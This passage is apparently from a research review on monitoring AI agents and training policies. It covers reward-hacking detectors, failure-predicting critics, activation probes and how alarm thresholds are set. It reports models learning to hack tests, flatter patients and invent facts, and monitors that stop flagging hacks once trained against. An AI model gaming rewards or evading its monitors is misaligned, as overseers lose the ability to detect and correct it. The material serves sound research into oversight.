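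A monitor's effect also depends on how the developer uses its alarms. Wong and colleagues varied the size of the penalty, the alarm threshold, and whether the penalty grew with the monitor's score. They also tried screening, which drops flagged outputs from training without penalising them. They compared these choices by measuring the size of the monitor's penalties relative to the rest of the reward in the first 20 steps.

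Stronger penalties led to less hacking, with a correlation of −0.65. They also tended to make probes less reliable, with a weaker correlation of magnitude 0.24. In the most extreme setting, with double penalties that grew with the monitor's score, 40% of runs collapsed into useless answers. *The Deception Problem*, a summary of results from the research group FAR.AI, is more favourable to strong penalties, reporting that heavy penalties for detected lies produced honest models when combined with a limit on how far the policy could move from an honest starting model.

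Screening kept the probes reliable but didn't reliably prevent hacking. Even with a perfect monitor, 4 of 10 runs ended in hacking, partly because the definition of a hack excluded programs that interfered with the tests but also solved the problem. These programs stayed in the training data and reinforced the interference. A detector can classify every example correctly under its definition of a hack and still leave related behaviour unpunished.

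From these and other experiments, Wong and colleagues recommend that developers

- test judges for robustness and for errors that are independent of one another, as well as for accuracy
- use larger language models as judges
- train probes on examples from the task itself where this is practical
- set a low alarm threshold, accepting more false alarms to catch more hacks
- screen outputs instead of penalising them when the monitor is a probe
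- include easier problems, so that honest work earns more reward.

The last recommendation concerns the difficulty of the problems rather than the monitor. On an easier set of problems, 60% of unmonitored runs ended in hacking, compared with 100% on the standard set.

The researchers then tried several of these changes on two other tasks. In one, the policy answered patients' medical questions and could earn partial credit by agreeing with a patient's wrong guess. The original probe didn't reduce this behaviour. The improved version used a lower threshold, which raised the TPR from 18% to 75% and the FPR from 10% to 48%. Together with screening and easier questions, it cut the hacking rate by 22 percentage points, to the level of a policy trained without the flaw, while task performance fell by about one point.

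The probe's standalone scores did not reflect this improvement. Its AUROC was 0.65 at both thresholds, and its accuracy went from 62% to 61%. The experiment changed three things at once, so the lower threshold may not account for all of the improvement. But a developer choosing the threshold by accuracy would have had no reason to lower it.

In the other task, the policy wrote short biographies with too much reward for detail, and it learned to invent facts. An improved judge cut the hacking rate by 86 points, while an improved probe cut it by only 9. The probe caught 68% of hacks in the test before training, but only about 30% of those that emerged during training. This is a direct measurement of the kind of fall in TPR that the break-even calculation for lie detectors implies.

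All these results come from one small model, on tasks where the researchers knew the flaw in advance. Wong and colleagues also stress that no method fully prevented hacking without some loss of performance.

### Penalties in the reward and in the loss

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, compared two ways of training against a monitor that reads the policy's activations. In reward shaping, the monitor's alarms lower the reward, and the update makes the penalised output less likely. A direct loss penalty adds the monitor's score to the training loss. The gradient then passes through the monitor into the policy's weights, so an update can lower an output's score without making that output less likely.

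They trained the monitors before the policy, GPT-OSS-20B, had learned to hack. Another language model wrote examples of honest and dishonest solutions to programming problems, and the monitors learned from the policy's activations as it processed these examples. The main monitor, RET, is a small network that summarises these activations over time and gives each token (a short piece of text) a score for hacking. They first tested it on 553 responses from a later version of the policy that had learned to hack. RET flagged all 278 hacked responses and 14 of the 275 others, and its AUROC on individual tokens was 0.995.

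They then trained GPT-OSS-20B for 720 steps with each method, three times per setting, keeping the monitors fixed. Afterwards, they fed the same 553 responses through each trained policy to see whether its monitor still worked.

| Use of the monitor | Runs in which hacking stayed low | Known hacks flagged afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping, RET | 3 of 3 | Nearly all |
| Reward shaping, linear probe | 3 of 3 | Nearly all |
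| Loss penalty, RET | 0 of 3 | None |
| Loss penalty, RET variant | 2 of 3 | None |
| Loss penalty, linear probe | 0 of 3 | None |
| Loss penalty, difference of means | 0 of 3 | None |

The difference-of-means monitor scores activations along the line between the average hacking activation and the average honest one. It failed as a reward signal because it flagged ordinary text as well as hacking, and the reward fell to zero. The researchers stopped that run at step 90.

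A short training run would have made the direct penalty look more effective than it was. Both versions of RET kept hacking low for roughly the first 300 steps, but hacking returned later in four of the six runs. Even in the two successful runs, the monitor had stopped raising alarms, so the absence of alarms was no longer evidence that the policy wasn't hacking.

This failure would barely have shown up in AUROC. After training with the direct penalty, the standard version of RET still had an AUROC of 0.992 to 0.993 on individual tokens, yet it flagged no responses. Hacking tokens still scored above honest ones, but too few crossed the original threshold. Ustaomeroglu and Qu suggest recalibrating or updating monitors during this kind of training, but they didn't test whether that would restore control over the policy.

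Higher initial accuracy brought no measurable benefit either. RET detected hacking better than the linear probe before training, but reward shaping with the two monitors produced similar policies. Both suppressed hacking almost completely, so RET could not have reduced it much more than the probe did.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) also found that passing gradients through a probe's score made the original probe much less reliable, even when training suppressed the hacking. Without those gradients, the probe stayed largely reliable. Fitting a new linear probe to the trained model restored monitoring in most settings, but this requires labelled examples, and the developer has to know that the old probe has failed.

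Wong and colleagues are less optimistic about reward penalties, which were enough to make their probes unreliable. The monitors' initial quality may explain the difference. Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained theirs on examples of the specific hacks available to the policy, and RET caught every hacked response in the first test, so few hacks would have earned a reward. Wong and colleagues' probe was trained on other tasks and caught only half. When they trained a probe on hacks from their own programming task, it reached 94% accuracy and suppressed hacking much better. This probe stayed reliable when they repeated the runs that had supplied its training examples. In new runs, with the problems in a different order, it still suppressed hacking but became less reliable.

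## A failure predictor that interrupts agents

Developers can also use a monitor without training on it, by acting on its alarms while an agent works. Vasudev and colleagues did this in the experiment where MiniMax-M2.1 lost about 26 percentage points. Their monitor, which they call a critic, is a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They fine-tuned it on 7,636 steps from agents' runs, labelling each step by whether the whole run succeeded. Its AUROC was 0.936 on 1,372 steps from other tasks.

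When the predicted probability of failure exceeded 0.6, the system either rolled back the agent's last action and let the agent try again, or warned that failure was likely. Each run allowed up to 15 actions and three interventions.

The researchers also tested both responses with calibrated scores. Calibration divided the critic's log-odds by a constant fitted for each agent, which changes the number of alarms but not that agent's AUROC. For GLM-4.7 the constant was 8.81, so only a raw score above about 97% triggered an alarm. Interventions fell from 2.50 to 0.73 per task.

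The three benchmarks were HotPotQA (100 questions that require facts from several documents), GAIA (30 assistant tasks involving web browsing and other tools) and ALFWorld (202 household tasks in a simulator). The critic was not trained on any ALFWorld runs. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over two or three runs. Results for raw scores come first, followed by those for calibrated scores.

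| Benchmark | Agent | Alone | Rollback | Warning | Best change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 | 53.3 / 54.7 | 51.3 / 49.7 | −2.3 |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 70.3 / 68.7 | 67.3 / 66.7 | 0.0 |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 38.0 / 38.5 | 34.7 / 36.7 | −25.5 |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9 | 14.5 / 12.2 | 8.9 / 10.0 | −4.4 |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4 | 23.3 / 27.8 | 23.3 / 31.1 | −3.3 |
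| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7 | 13.3 / 16.7 | 12.2 / 14.4 | −30.0 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8 | 7.9 / 6.9 | 8.6 / 7.8 | +2.8 |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7 | 15.8 / 15.0 | 15.3 / 13.4 | +1.1 |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1 | 16.6 / 15.8 | 15.3 / 16.5 | +0.5 |

Three of the twelve ALFWorld results are 0.3 to 1.3 points below the agent's score without intervention, although Vasudev and colleagues write that no intervention lowered performance on that benchmark.

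The paper attributes MiniMax's losses partly to calibration, which barely reduced its interventions. But calibration can't explain the results with raw scores, where the agents were interrupted about equally often (2.78 interventions per task for MiniMax and 2.50 for GLM). In that setting, MiniMax lost 26 points on HotPotQA with rollback, while GLM lost none, so the two agents must have responded differently to being interrupted. MiniMax often got stuck in repeated rollbacks and ran out of steps, and the share of its HotPotQA runs that ended with no answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

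### Recoveries and disruptions

To analyse these results, the researchers ran each task with and without interventions. A recovery is a task that the agent fails alone but solves with interventions, and a disruption is the reverse. Let p be the agent's failure rate alone, r the share of those failures that become recoveries, and d the share of its successes that become disruptions. Recoveries are then a fraction p·r of all tasks and disruptions a fraction (1 − p)·d, so

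change in success rate = p·r − (1 − p)·d.

In one run of the 100 HotPotQA questions, Qwen failed 42 without interventions. Interventions recovered 7 of these failures and disrupted 11 of the 58 successes, so the recovery rate r is 0.17 and the disruption rate d is 0.19. The success rate therefore changed by 0.07 − 0.11, a loss of four percentage points.

Interventions help when p·r is greater than (1 − p)·d. Solving for p gives a threshold:

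p* = d/(r + d).

Here p* is 0.53, above Qwen's failure rate of 0.42. When r and d are equal, interventions help only if the agent fails more than half its tasks.

In one disruption, Qwen was asked for a Cantonese slang term for Westerners. Alone, it immediately gave the correct answer, "gweilo". After three interventions, it gave Chinese characters instead of the English term. Vasudev and colleagues report that in every disruption they analysed, the agent alone had solved the task within its first two steps, and they advise against intervening that early. But waiting can remove the benefit of intervening. On ALFWorld, when they allowed interventions only late in a run, Qwen's success rate was 4.3% with rollback and 5.8% with warnings, compared with 5.8% alone.

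The formula is an identity, so it always holds when r and d come from the same runs as the result. It makes a prediction only when a developer measures r and d on some tasks and applies them to others. The counts in the paper's appendix also don't match the main table. For HotPotQA and GAIA together, MiniMax has 61 recoveries and 62 disruptions in the appendix, which would mean almost no change, while GLM has 58 recoveries and 13 disruptions, which would mean a clear gain. These counts therefore can't support the paper's claim that the rates explain the differences between agents.

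Some recoveries and disruptions would occur without any intervention, because agents behave differently from run to run. In *WatchPoint* (2026), 11.5% of 980 web development tasks changed between pass and fail across two runs with identical settings, even at temperature 0, which is meant to remove randomness. An intervention that does nothing would produce equal numbers of recoveries and disruptions on average, in which case the formula gives p* = p. A developer should therefore also measure r and d between two runs without interventions, to see how much of each is due to chance.

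### What a 50-task pilot can predict

Vasudev and colleagues propose measuring the three rates on about 50 tasks before deployment. In their pilot with Qwen on ALFWorld, p was 0.89, r was 0.12 and d was 0.56. The threshold is 0.56/0.68 = 0.82, below the failure rate, so interventions should help. The predicted gain is

0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 = 0.045,

or 4.5 points. The pilot itself measured a gain of 4.7 points with rollback. The difference is only rounding, since the calculation uses the pilot's own results.

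The published rates are consistent with 150 runs (50 tasks, three times each) in which the agent alone succeeded 16 times. Interventions would then have turned 16 failures into successes (recoveries) and 9 successes into failures (disruptions). That makes the disruption rate 9 out of 16, with a 95% interval of about 0.33 to 0.77. If interventions had no effect on the success rate, the 25 changed outcomes would split at least as favourably as 16 to 9 about 11% of the time, so the pilot suggested a gain but didn't establish it.

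On the full set of 202 tasks, Qwen alone failed 94% of the time. With the pilot's r and d, the formula predicts

0.942 × 0.12 − 0.058 × 0.56 = 0.081,

a gain of about 8 points. The best response gained 2.8 points, and rollback, the response tested in the pilot, gained 1.1 or 2.1. (The text of the paper also gives 4.7 points for rollback on the full set, but that is the pilot's figure.)

The prediction had the right sign but was far too large, probably because p and r are not independent. Adding tasks that the agent can never solve raises p and lowers r. If d stayed at 0.56, rollback's gain of 2.1 points implies a recovery rate of about 6%, half the rate in the pilot. So an agent that fails more often won't necessarily benefit more from interventions, because its extra failures may be unrecoverable.

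Even the sign of the effect is uncertain. The 2.8-point gain has a p-value of 0.014, but the researchers tested four versions of the intervention, and their correction for multiple tests requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.0125. However, Qwen scored 5.4% to 5.9% in its three runs alone and 7.4% to 10.4% in the three with raw-score warnings, so the ranges don't overlap. A single pair of runs could not have detected such a small gain. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times per configuration and found that the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

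A small pilot is better suited to detecting serious harm. A loss like MiniMax's on HotPotQA would mean about 13 fewer successes in 50 tasks, which would rarely happen by chance.

### Larger critics and second attempts

A more accurate critic might have done less harm, but Vasudev and colleagues didn't get one by using a larger model. Four critics with 14 billion parameters had AUROCs of 0.752 to 0.927, all below the small critic's 0.936. The researchers suggest that the training data were not varied enough for a larger model to help. They used only the small critic for interventions.

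They also estimated the gain from a perfect critic with rollback on HotPotQA. Such a critic interrupts only runs that would otherwise fail, so d is zero and the gain is p·r. For comparison, they calculated the gain from letting the agent finish two attempts and always choosing the better one.

| Agent | Gain, perfect critic | Gain, better of two attempts | Failures rescued by interruption | Failures rescued by a second attempt |
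|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 7.7 points | 11.0 points | 18% | 26% |
| GLM-4.7 | 4.7 points | 6.7 points | 16% | 23% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 4.0 points | 11.0 points | 11% | 31% |

The last two columns are the gains divided by each agent's failure rate. Starting again rescued more failures than rollback did for all three agents. But a second full attempt roughly doubles the compute, and someone or something has to recognise the better answer.

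Vasudev and colleagues had the critic choose between two finished attempts on 19 tasks where one had succeeded and the other had failed. It chose the successful attempt 9 times, no better than chance. Nineteen tasks are too few for a precise estimate, but the result is surprising for a critic with an AUROC of 0.936.

### Hard tasks and bad runs

The earlier example of two programming tasks showed that a predictor can get a high AUROC just by recognising the harder task. In October 2026, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues separated this ability from that of recognising bad runs, using datasets in which the same agent attempted each task several times. Let w be the share of success–failure pairs in which both runs come from the same agent and task. Then

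pooled AUROC = w · A_within + (1 − w) · A_cross,

where A_within is the AUROC over those pairs and A_cross is the AUROC over all the others. In the two-task example, w is 0.18, A_within is 0.5 and A_cross is 0.988, which gives 0.90. In one dataset of 67,074 coding runs, w was only 0.000034, so a monitor's ability to recognise bad runs had practically no effect on its pooled AUROC.

The next table shows results for about 80,000 runs by three Llama 3 models on coding tasks. The first four predictors received only the beginning of each run.

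| What the predictor saw | Pooled AUROC | AUROC within the same agent and task |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| Only how often the agent fails the task | 0.945 | 0.500 |

The last predictor had no access to the run it was scoring, yet it matched the AUROC of Vasudev and colleagues' critic. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues didn't test that critic, but its AUROC could also reflect task difficulty. Its 1,372 test steps came from only 21 tasks, and the one test it failed was choosing between finished attempts at the same task, where task difficulty can't help.

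The distinction also affects claims about very early prediction. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) reports that probes on an agent's activations predict failure from the first round of interaction. Stopping the flagged runs saved 60% of generated tokens in one test environment, with a target of keeping 90% of the successful runs. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained similar probes on two coding models and got average within-task AUROCs of 0.509 and 0.513, close to chance, although the activations almost perfectly predicted which code repository a task came from. The two results are compatible, because a probe that detects nearly hopeless tasks can save many tokens even if it can't tell failed runs from successful runs of the same task.

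Bad runs may become harder to spot as agents improve. Across 17 models in one dataset, the rank correlation between capability and within-task AUROC was −0.66. AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model and below 0.5 for the two strongest. The models also differed in other ways, so capability may not be the cause.

### Stopping runs to save compute

Even if intervening can't make a run succeed, stopping it early could free compute for other tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested this by replaying recorded runs of 250 coding tasks under a fixed token budget. Each time a strategy chose a task, it drew one of the recorded runs, and the tokens used were deducted from the budget. The score was the number of different tasks solved.

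One strategy went through the tasks in order and stopped runs that a monitor flagged after five turns. Another used a different model's past results to favour tasks that were likely to succeed using little of the budget. The stopping strategy solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than the task-choosing strategy, depending on the budget, and did no better than going through the tasks in order without a monitor. Adding the monitor to the task-choosing strategy lowered its total by 0.6 to 4.2 tasks, which could be due to chance.

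The researchers then simulated better monitors and found that stopping agents became worthwhile at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens and 0.93 with 5 million. On a second dataset, even a perfect monitor didn't help at budgets of 2 to 10 million tokens.

The comparison suits a developer who wants to solve as many tasks as possible and can leave the hardest ones undone. Someone who needs a particular task solved can't switch to an easier one. Choosing tasks also requires knowing something about their difficulty in advance, for example from another model's results.

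The monitor's own running cost matters too. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, compared monitors by the cost per solved task. Let g be the share of the agent's cost that stopping avoids, m the cost of monitoring as a share of the agent's original cost, and k the share of successful runs that the monitor stops. The cost per solved task is then multiplied by

(1 − g + m)/(1 − k).

Claude Opus 5 had the highest AUROC in the study, 0.747, when judging runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified. Its interruptions saved 16.0% of the agent's cost, but monitoring added 44.9%, and it stopped 4.3% of the runs that would have succeeded. Total cost was therefore 1.289 times the original for 0.957 times as many solved tasks, which raised the cost per solved task by 35%. A small trained monitor with an AUROC of 0.622 reduced the cost by 4.5% for another agent on the same benchmark. It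 stopped only 5% of failing runs, but it cost very little to run and kept 99% of the successes.

### The same alarms with a better response

The results from Vasudev and colleagues could reflect poor alarms or poor responses to them. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested different responses to the same alarms. Its monitor tracked Qwen3.6-27B as it repaired software, starting after the first 20 steps, when a run is hardest to judge. At a setting that allowed many false alarms, the monitor stopped 39% of runs. The researchers then restarted the agent, either from scratch or with optional access to the stopped run's code edits.

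Their published rates imply the following numbers per 1,000 tasks. Of the 388 runs stopped, 228 would have failed and 160 would have succeeded.

| Response to an alarm | Failures recovered | Successes lost | Net change | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart from scratch | 46 | 44 | +0.2 points | 18% |
| Restart with the old edits available | 66 | 14 | +5.2 points | 44% |

The monitor was equally accurate in both cases, so the difference came from the response alone. The old edits rescued more failures and let wrongly stopped runs continue from useful work.

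The same response can also affect two agents in opposite ways. Wang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 give agents written feedback during the run. The feedback raised the success rate of the weaker Qwen3.5-9B by 4.2 points and lowered that of Qwen3.6-27B by 3.2 points.

Specific feedback is more likely to help than a general warning. Jin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, gave Qwen3.5-9B any error messages from its run and up to three retries. On two versions of HotPotQA, this fixed 63.5% and 24.2% of the failures that had produced a visible error, but less than 2% of the rest. A message that failure is likely doesn't tell the agent what went wrong. Vasudev and colleagues also let the agent's own model write an explanation when the critic raised an alarm. On HotPotQA, this raised Qwen's success rate from 49.7% with the standard warning to 54.0%, still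 below the 57.0% it achieved alone. The same change lowered MiniMax's success rate from 36.7% to 24.7%.

Naik, Chari and colleagues (2026) had more success in *AdaPRA* with a supervisor that looks for evidence of an error before it interrupts. The supervisor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads a data-science agent's files, runs its own checks and suggests fixes. In one case, it found that a wrong file path had made every test recording load as silence, although the agent had seen no error. With the supervisor, the best of the agent's five attempts ranked an average of 8.2 percentile points higher across 38 prediction competitions. Some of the supervisor's criteria came from earlier runs on the same competitions, so the gain may be smaller on new ones.

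Vasudev and colleagues therefore responded to alarms too crudely to show that intervening can't work. But their critic's alarms were also poor, despite its high AUROC. In the run where Qwen alone failed 42 of 100 questions, the critic triggered at least three interventions on 78, so at least 36 of those were questions Qwen could answer by itself. In a separate comparison, Qwen scored 51% with the critic's rollbacks and 49% with equally frequent rollbacks at random steps. Neither finding is much evidence of how a critic that could reliably recognise bad runs would perform.

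### Measuring the effect of each intervention

A pilot measures the effect of all interventions together, so it can't identify the useful ones. *Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) instead randomises each decision about whether to intervene. Whenever the agent proposes to use a tool, a virtual coin toss determines whether a stronger model reviews the proposal. The reviewer can approve the proposal, replace it, or ask the customer for more information. The effect of reviewing a particular kind of proposal is the difference in final success with and without review.

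They tried this with GPT-5 nano as a customer-service agent and GPT-6 Luna as the reviewer. From 2,280 randomised runs, they estimated the effect of nine rules, each of which always sends one kind of proposal to the reviewer. All nine estimates were positive. The researchers then ran the agent 456 times under each rule, and all nine produced gains.

On a benchmark of phone tasks, reviewing all calls to time and calculation tools had an estimated effect of 1.8 points, but the 95% interval included zero (−0.2 to 3.8). Reviewing only calls that construct a timestamp added 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6). The researchers examined 49 groups of tool calls on this benchmark, so two or three intervals would exclude zero by chance even if review had no effect. They recommend confirming promising groups in a separate trial.

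## Activation probes turned into alarms

Running a language model as a monitor on every step of every task takes a lot of compute. An activation probe takes far less, because it reuses activations that the monitored model has already computed. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) report that probes use about a millionth of the compute. Developers can therefore run a probe on every step, which makes its false alarms more important.

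A probe only returns scores. To turn them into alarms, a developer has to decide how to combine the scores from one message or task, which threshold triggers an alarm, and how many false alarms are acceptable.

### Combining scores

Suppose a 200-token message contains a harmful passage of ten tokens. The probe gives each of those tokens 0.9 and every other token 0.1. The average score is 0.14, not much above the 0.104 of a harmless message in which a single token happens to score 0.9. The maximum score is 0.9 for both. The highest average over any ten-token window separates the two much better in this example, at 0.9 for the harmful message and 0.18 for the harmless one.

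The best rule depends on the task. McKenzie and colleagues wanted to detect high-stakes conversations, such as requests for medical advice, and rules that used every token worked best. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) looked for requests for help with cyberattacks. On long inputs, a learned weighted average raised too many false alarms, and rules that take a maximum worked better.

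A monitor also has to combine an agent's scores over the steps of a task. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) raises an alarm when the running score first reaches the threshold, and counts any successful run with an alarm as a false alarm. With thresholds meant to flag 10% of successful runs, its monitor flagged 56% to 93% of failed runs, depending on the benchmark.

### Rare harms and repeated checks

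Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor has a TPR of 72% and an FPR of 5%. Out of a million requests, 100 are harmful, and the monitor catches 72. It also flags 5% of the other 999,900, producing about 50,000 false alarms, or 694 for each catch. For half of the alarms to be real, the FPR would have to be about 0.007%.

Each false alarm takes effort to investigate, and *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) notes that repeated false warnings make people less willing to respond to later ones. But 50,000 alarms may be acceptable if each one only triggers an automatic check that takes little compute. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases at an FPR of 1%. They concluded that it could not be used alone where false alarms directly affect users, but could be a first filter for a monitor that needs more compute. Kramár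 and colleagues relied on their probe when its score was very high or very low, and sent the remaining 8% of cases to a language model. The combination made fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone, although the error bars were wide.

Repeated checks create a separate problem, as in the earlier example where a 5% false alarm rate per step became 40% over ten independent steps. With a rate of p per check, the probability of at least one false alarm in n independent checks is

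1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each check has a 5% false alarm rate and the checks are independent, a task with twenty checks has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Keeping the rate at 5% per task over ten checks requires a rate of about 0.5% per check. But checks of the same task are rarely independent. Gao points out that ten checks at 5% each could therefore produce a per-task rate anywhere from 5%, if alarms always occur together, to 50%, if no task ever has more than one.

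*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) tests a probe that reads an AI agent's activations before each output while another agent presses it for up to 20 rounds to reveal a secret. The probe had an AUROC of 0.98 on the test runs of Qwen3-32B. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless outputs, it caught 31 of the 38 outputs that leaked the secret (82%).

Runs in which the agent never gave in had a median of 23 scored outputs. If false alarms were independent, 69% of these runs would have had at least one. The actual figure was 59%, because alarms clustered in the same runs. If an alarm stops the agent, this threshold would stop most well-behaved runs. A stricter threshold that flagged about one in twenty well-behaved runs caught the leak in only 10 of 38 leaking runs (26%). This result is probably optimistic, because Raghav chose the stricter threshold on the test runs.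 A threshold chosen on the training runs flagged 29% of the well-behaved test runs.

### How many safe cases a threshold needs

Developers usually set a threshold by scoring a sample of safe cases. Suppose 5% of all safe cases would score above some value c, and the developer sets the threshold at the highest score in a sample of m independent safe cases. The true false positive rate exceeds 5% only if all m cases score below c, which has a probability of 0.95ᵐ. This probability falls below 5% when m reaches 59, so 59 cases are enough to establish with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is at most 5%. A limit of 10% needs 29 cases, and a limit of 1% needs 299.

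With more safe cases, the developer can certify a lower threshold, which catches more bad cases. For a 5% budget, Gao could set the threshold at the second-highest score among 100 safe cases, or at the twelfth-highest among 372.

Thresholds are often set on small samples. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) describes probes that detect harmful instructions to robots, with thresholds set for a 1% FPR on only 40 to 47 safe examples. With so few examples, even a threshold at the highest safe score can only certify that the FPR is below 6% to 7%. The paper therefore describes its alarm rates as only indicative.

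The certificate also assumes that later cases come from the same distribution as the sample, and it gives no information about how many bad cases the monitor will catch.

### Gao's four settings

Gao applied these rules to four prediction tasks: whether a message involves high stakes (using McKenzie and colleagues' data), whether a language model will refuse a request, whether an agent will obey an attacker's instruction hidden in a tool's output, and whether a web agent will fail its task. For each task, Gao compared monitors that use text alone, activations alone, or both. The table shows the share of bad cases caught at each budget, with the actual false alarm rate in brackets. For the refusal task, a bad case is a request the model refuses.

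| Task | Monitor | AUROC | 5% budget | 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes | Text | 0.940 | 38% (0.3%) | 67% (5.0%) |
| High stakes | Combined | 0.957 | 64% (0.7%) | 74% (2.3%) |
| Refusal | Text | 0.899 | 61% (4.7%) | 74% (11.8%) |
| Refusal | Combined | 0.935 | 72% (2.4%) | 78% (9.1%) |
| Hidden instruction | Text | 0.786 | 5% (2.7%) | 58% (20.0%) |
| Hidden instruction | Probe, final token | 0.803 | 5% (0%) | 53% (18.7%) |
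| Hidden instruction | Probe, average over tokens | 0.922 | 0% (0%) | 11% (0%) |

Activations clearly helped in the first two tasks. At the 5% budget, adding them raised the share caught by 26 percentage points for high stakes (95% interval 15 to 43) and by 11 points for refusals (8 to 14). At the 10% budget, the gains were smaller, and the high-stakes gain could be due to chance. The text monitor for high stakes used only words and phrases, so a better text monitor might have closed part of the gap.

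All of these monitors missed Gao's target of catching 80% of bad cases at both budgets. That target is a convention, though, and the high-stakes result partly reflects a shortage of safe cases. Gao had only 69 safe cases for setting thresholds, so he had to use the highest score as the threshold for the 5% budget. The threshold chosen for the 10% budget flagged only 2.3% of safe test messages and caught 74% of high-stakes ones. With more safe cases, it might have been certified for the 5% budget too.

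The hidden-instruction task comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use tools for tasks such as managing email. Gao ran each test case ten times with different random seeds, using Qwen2.5-7B as the agent. The monitor read the activations just after the agent received the tool output containing the attacker's instruction.

The probe that averaged over tokens had a high AUROC but missed all 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the attacker. The AUROC compares single attempts, while the detection rate covers cases of up to ten attempts. A case counted as a false alarm if any of its safe attempts triggered the monitor, and as a catch if any of its unsafe attempts did.

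Using ten attempts per case makes low false alarm rates hard to reach. Of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt, 31 also had a safe one, and the monitor read both before the agent had chosen its action. The two kinds of attempt may therefore have looked much alike, in which case a threshold high enough to avoid flagging the safe attempts would have missed many unsafe ones. When Gao used one attempt per case, the text monitor caught 5 of 14 unsafe cases at the 5% budget, compared with 2 of 38 using ten. Gao chose ten attempts to represent systems that may retry a task, and says that this doesn't estimate performance when an agent runs only once.

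The averaging probe's threshold was also higher than necessary. At the threshold set for the 10% budget, the probe caught 4 of the 38 cases and raised no false alarms on the test set. A lower threshold would therefore have made the result less striking, but it would not have made the probe useful.

The 10% thresholds of the other monitors failed in the opposite direction. The final-token probe raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases (18.7%), although its threshold had a certified upper limit of 8.9%. The text and combined monitors each raised 15 (20%). Gao calculates a 0.2% chance of 14 or more false alarms from the final-token probe if the test cases resembled those used to set its threshold, so the two sets probably differed.

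Gao labels the AgentDojo test under-supported because its design required at least 40 unsafe cases and it had only 38. Two more cases would hardly have changed the main result, since the 95% interval for 0 catches out of 38 extends only to about 9%. A bigger limitation is that the test used one small agent and one kind of attack, and most of its evidence about low thresholds came from a few cases. At the 5% budget, for example, all the catches were in tasks that used the messaging app Slack.

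For the web agent, the probe had an AUROC of 0.874, but Gao set no threshold because the 23 independent safe cases available for setting one were too few for either budget. A monitor that never raises an alarm has an FPR of zero, but reporting that as a success would be misleading.

Probes can do well at low false positive rates. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that, at a false positive rate of 1%, a probe caught more sabotage by AI agents than any text monitor tested. But the researchers set each threshold on the same safe steps they used for the test, so the false positive rate on new steps could be higher.

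### Partial AUROC and costs

Partial AUROC is the area under the ROC curve over a limited range of false positive rates, such as 0 to 10%. Dividing it by the width of the range gives the average true positive rate within that range.

Hypothetical Monitor A catches 60% of bad cases with no false alarms and can't distinguish the rest from safe cases. Its TPR therefore rises in a straight line from 60% to 100% as FPR goes from 0 to 100%. Hypothetical Monitor B's TPR rises in a straight line from 0 to 100% as FPR goes from 0 to 20%, then stays at 100%.

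| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Average TPR for FPRs of 0 to 10% | 62% | 25% |
| TPR at an FPR of 5% | 62% | 25% |

B has the higher AUROC, but A is much better for an operator who can tolerate few false alarms.

Gao found a case in the refusal task where choosing between two monitors by full AUROC would have meant picking the worse one for a 10% FPR budget. Training the monitor to maximise partial AUROC up to an FPR of 10% lowered its full AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918. But at the 10% budget, the share of refusals caught rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, and false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%.

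Gao then tried the same approach with a 5% budget, and the share caught fell from 71.9% to 57.4%, possibly because only the highest-scoring safe cases affect partial AUROC over such a narrow range, so the training depends on few examples. Gao had also seen the test results before trying partial AUROC, and therefore treats the successful example as exploratory. That example shows that AUROC and detection at a budget can move in opposite directions, but not that training on partial AUROC is generally better.

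Partial AUROC still averages over many thresholds. *Combining Biomarkers by Maximizing the True Positive Rate* (2019) proposes maximising the TPR at one fixed FPR instead, which produces a single decision rule. When the costs are known, an operator can also choose the threshold that maximises

b · TPR − c · FPR − cost of running the monitor,

where b is the total benefit of catching every bad case and c is the total cost of flagging every safe one. Both depend on how common bad cases are.

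Suppose a monitor for harmful requests had the same error rates as Gao's activation-only refusal monitor, and one request in 10,000 was harmful. At the threshold for the 5% budget, the monitor would catch 72 harmful requests per million and raise about 18,300 false alarms, or 254 per catch. The lower threshold for the 10% budget would add six catches and about 69,000 false alarms, or roughly 11,700 per extra catch. It is worth using only if stopping one more harmful request justifies that many false alarms.

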